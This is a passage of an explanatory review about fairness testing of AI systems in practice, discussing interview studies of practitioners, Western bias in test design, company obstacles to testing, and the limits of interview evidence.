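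These findings are compatible with those of Boufaied and colleagues if specialists and well-supported teams have made more progress than developers in general. The improvement may also partly reflect whom researchers chose to interview. Vaast, whose study is included in the review, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees reported a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, although greater awareness doesn't necessarily lead to more or better tests.

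### Whose idea of fairness a test uses

*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, a position paper with no new data, argues that fairness tests mainly reflect Western contexts, because Western ideas determine which groups testers compare, which harms they look for and which data they use. A test can't reveal that a speech program fails on a dialect if no one in the test data speaks it. Testers often use the majority group's performance as the standard, so they treat any departure from it as a deficiency. The paper also suggests that communities should be able to refuse an AI system altogether, an option that a test comparing error rates leaves out.

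The interviews give some support to the point about data. An engineer in Ecuador told Boufaied and colleagues that a US dataset did not match Ecuador's Black population, and that the model kept making mistakes on Black people. Research on testers has a similar imbalance, since only 9 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia.

The position paper also makes the stronger claim that current fairness testing does more to legitimise Western values as universal than to achieve justice. The interviews don't establish this. Once a team has chosen its groups and has correct labels, it calculates a gap in error rates the same way in Ecuador as in the United States. Culture matters more in choosing the groups, deciding what counts as an error and judging how much harm an error does.

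### Which obstacles a company could remove

Some obstacles come from the difficulty of the problem, and others from a company's budget, training or incentives. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. In interviews, they asked 12 people who check language-model systems for stereotypes and other demeaning portrayals of social groups why they often did not use published tests.

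Sometimes the tests did not measure what people needed. All 12 participants had rejected tests that were not specific enough to their product. One participant examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its examples only contained words about gender. Another said that a test produces a number but doesn't show when it becomes a problem. Other tests might have been useful, but the company's security rules or the data licence prevented their use, or nobody had time to look for them.

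Participants had similar difficulty measuring other disputed concepts, such as disinformation, but not things they could observe directly, such as whether a system generates phone numbers. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from measuring something people define differently. Accuracy tests can have the same problem if people disagree about the right answers.

Most of the five obstacles at the South American company combine both kinds of difficulty:

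| Obstacle | What a company could do | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unrepresentative data | Pay for more cases and better labels | Some groups are very small, and people may not disclose their group |
| Lack of time | Make a fairness test a condition of release | There may be many groups to compare |
| Missing tools and metrics | Buy or build tools that fit its way of working | Someone must still choose a criterion and a tolerance |
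| Gaps in knowledge | Train staff and consult outside experts | No team knows every group that a global product affects |
| Black-box behaviour | Negotiate access to a supplier's model | Access may not reveal what caused a gap |

In the survey *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), 49% of respondents cited a lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge, and 54% cited a lack of clear guidelines. A company or regulator could write guidelines fairly quickly, but the missing data would often be harder to supply. Most respondents (62%) relied on anonymising data as a main way to reduce bias. If this removes people's sex or ethnicity from the records, it also removes the labels testers need to compare groups.

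Incentives can matter more than technical difficulty. A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. Even a requirement may not be enough. Deng and colleagues report that organisations in regulated fields such as finance and health care often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned qualified people to do it.

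The two kinds of obstacle can also reinforce each other, since technical difficulty can contribute to a lack of support. A manager may refuse to pay for a fairness test because it needs scarce data and might not identify anything to fix. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to reduce.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

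Interviewees may describe their work as more careful than it is, or leave out failures that would embarrass their employers. Many people decline to be interviewed. Harvey and colleagues got only one interview from unsolicited emails to 73 people, and potential participants often cited confidentiality. Those who agreed may have had more trouble with published tests than others did.

The samples are also small. Four projects at one company can show that an obstacle exists, but not how common it is in the industry. The interviews there lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and the researchers used a language model to extract relevant passages from the transcripts. They checked a fifth of the extracted passages against the transcripts, which could catch misquotations but might not reveal passages the model had missed.

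Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests because some of them share authors. Ronnie de Souza Santos co-wrote the company study, the study of 26 practitioners and the position paper. Three researchers worked on both the 2019 study and the review of 161 papers.

Watching people work would help to check what they say in interviews. But of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work. Interviews also can't show how much harder a fairness test would be than an accuracy test if both had the same support. To measure this, researchers could give comparable teams the same model, time and budget, and ask some to estimate the model's accuracy and others its fairness gaps.
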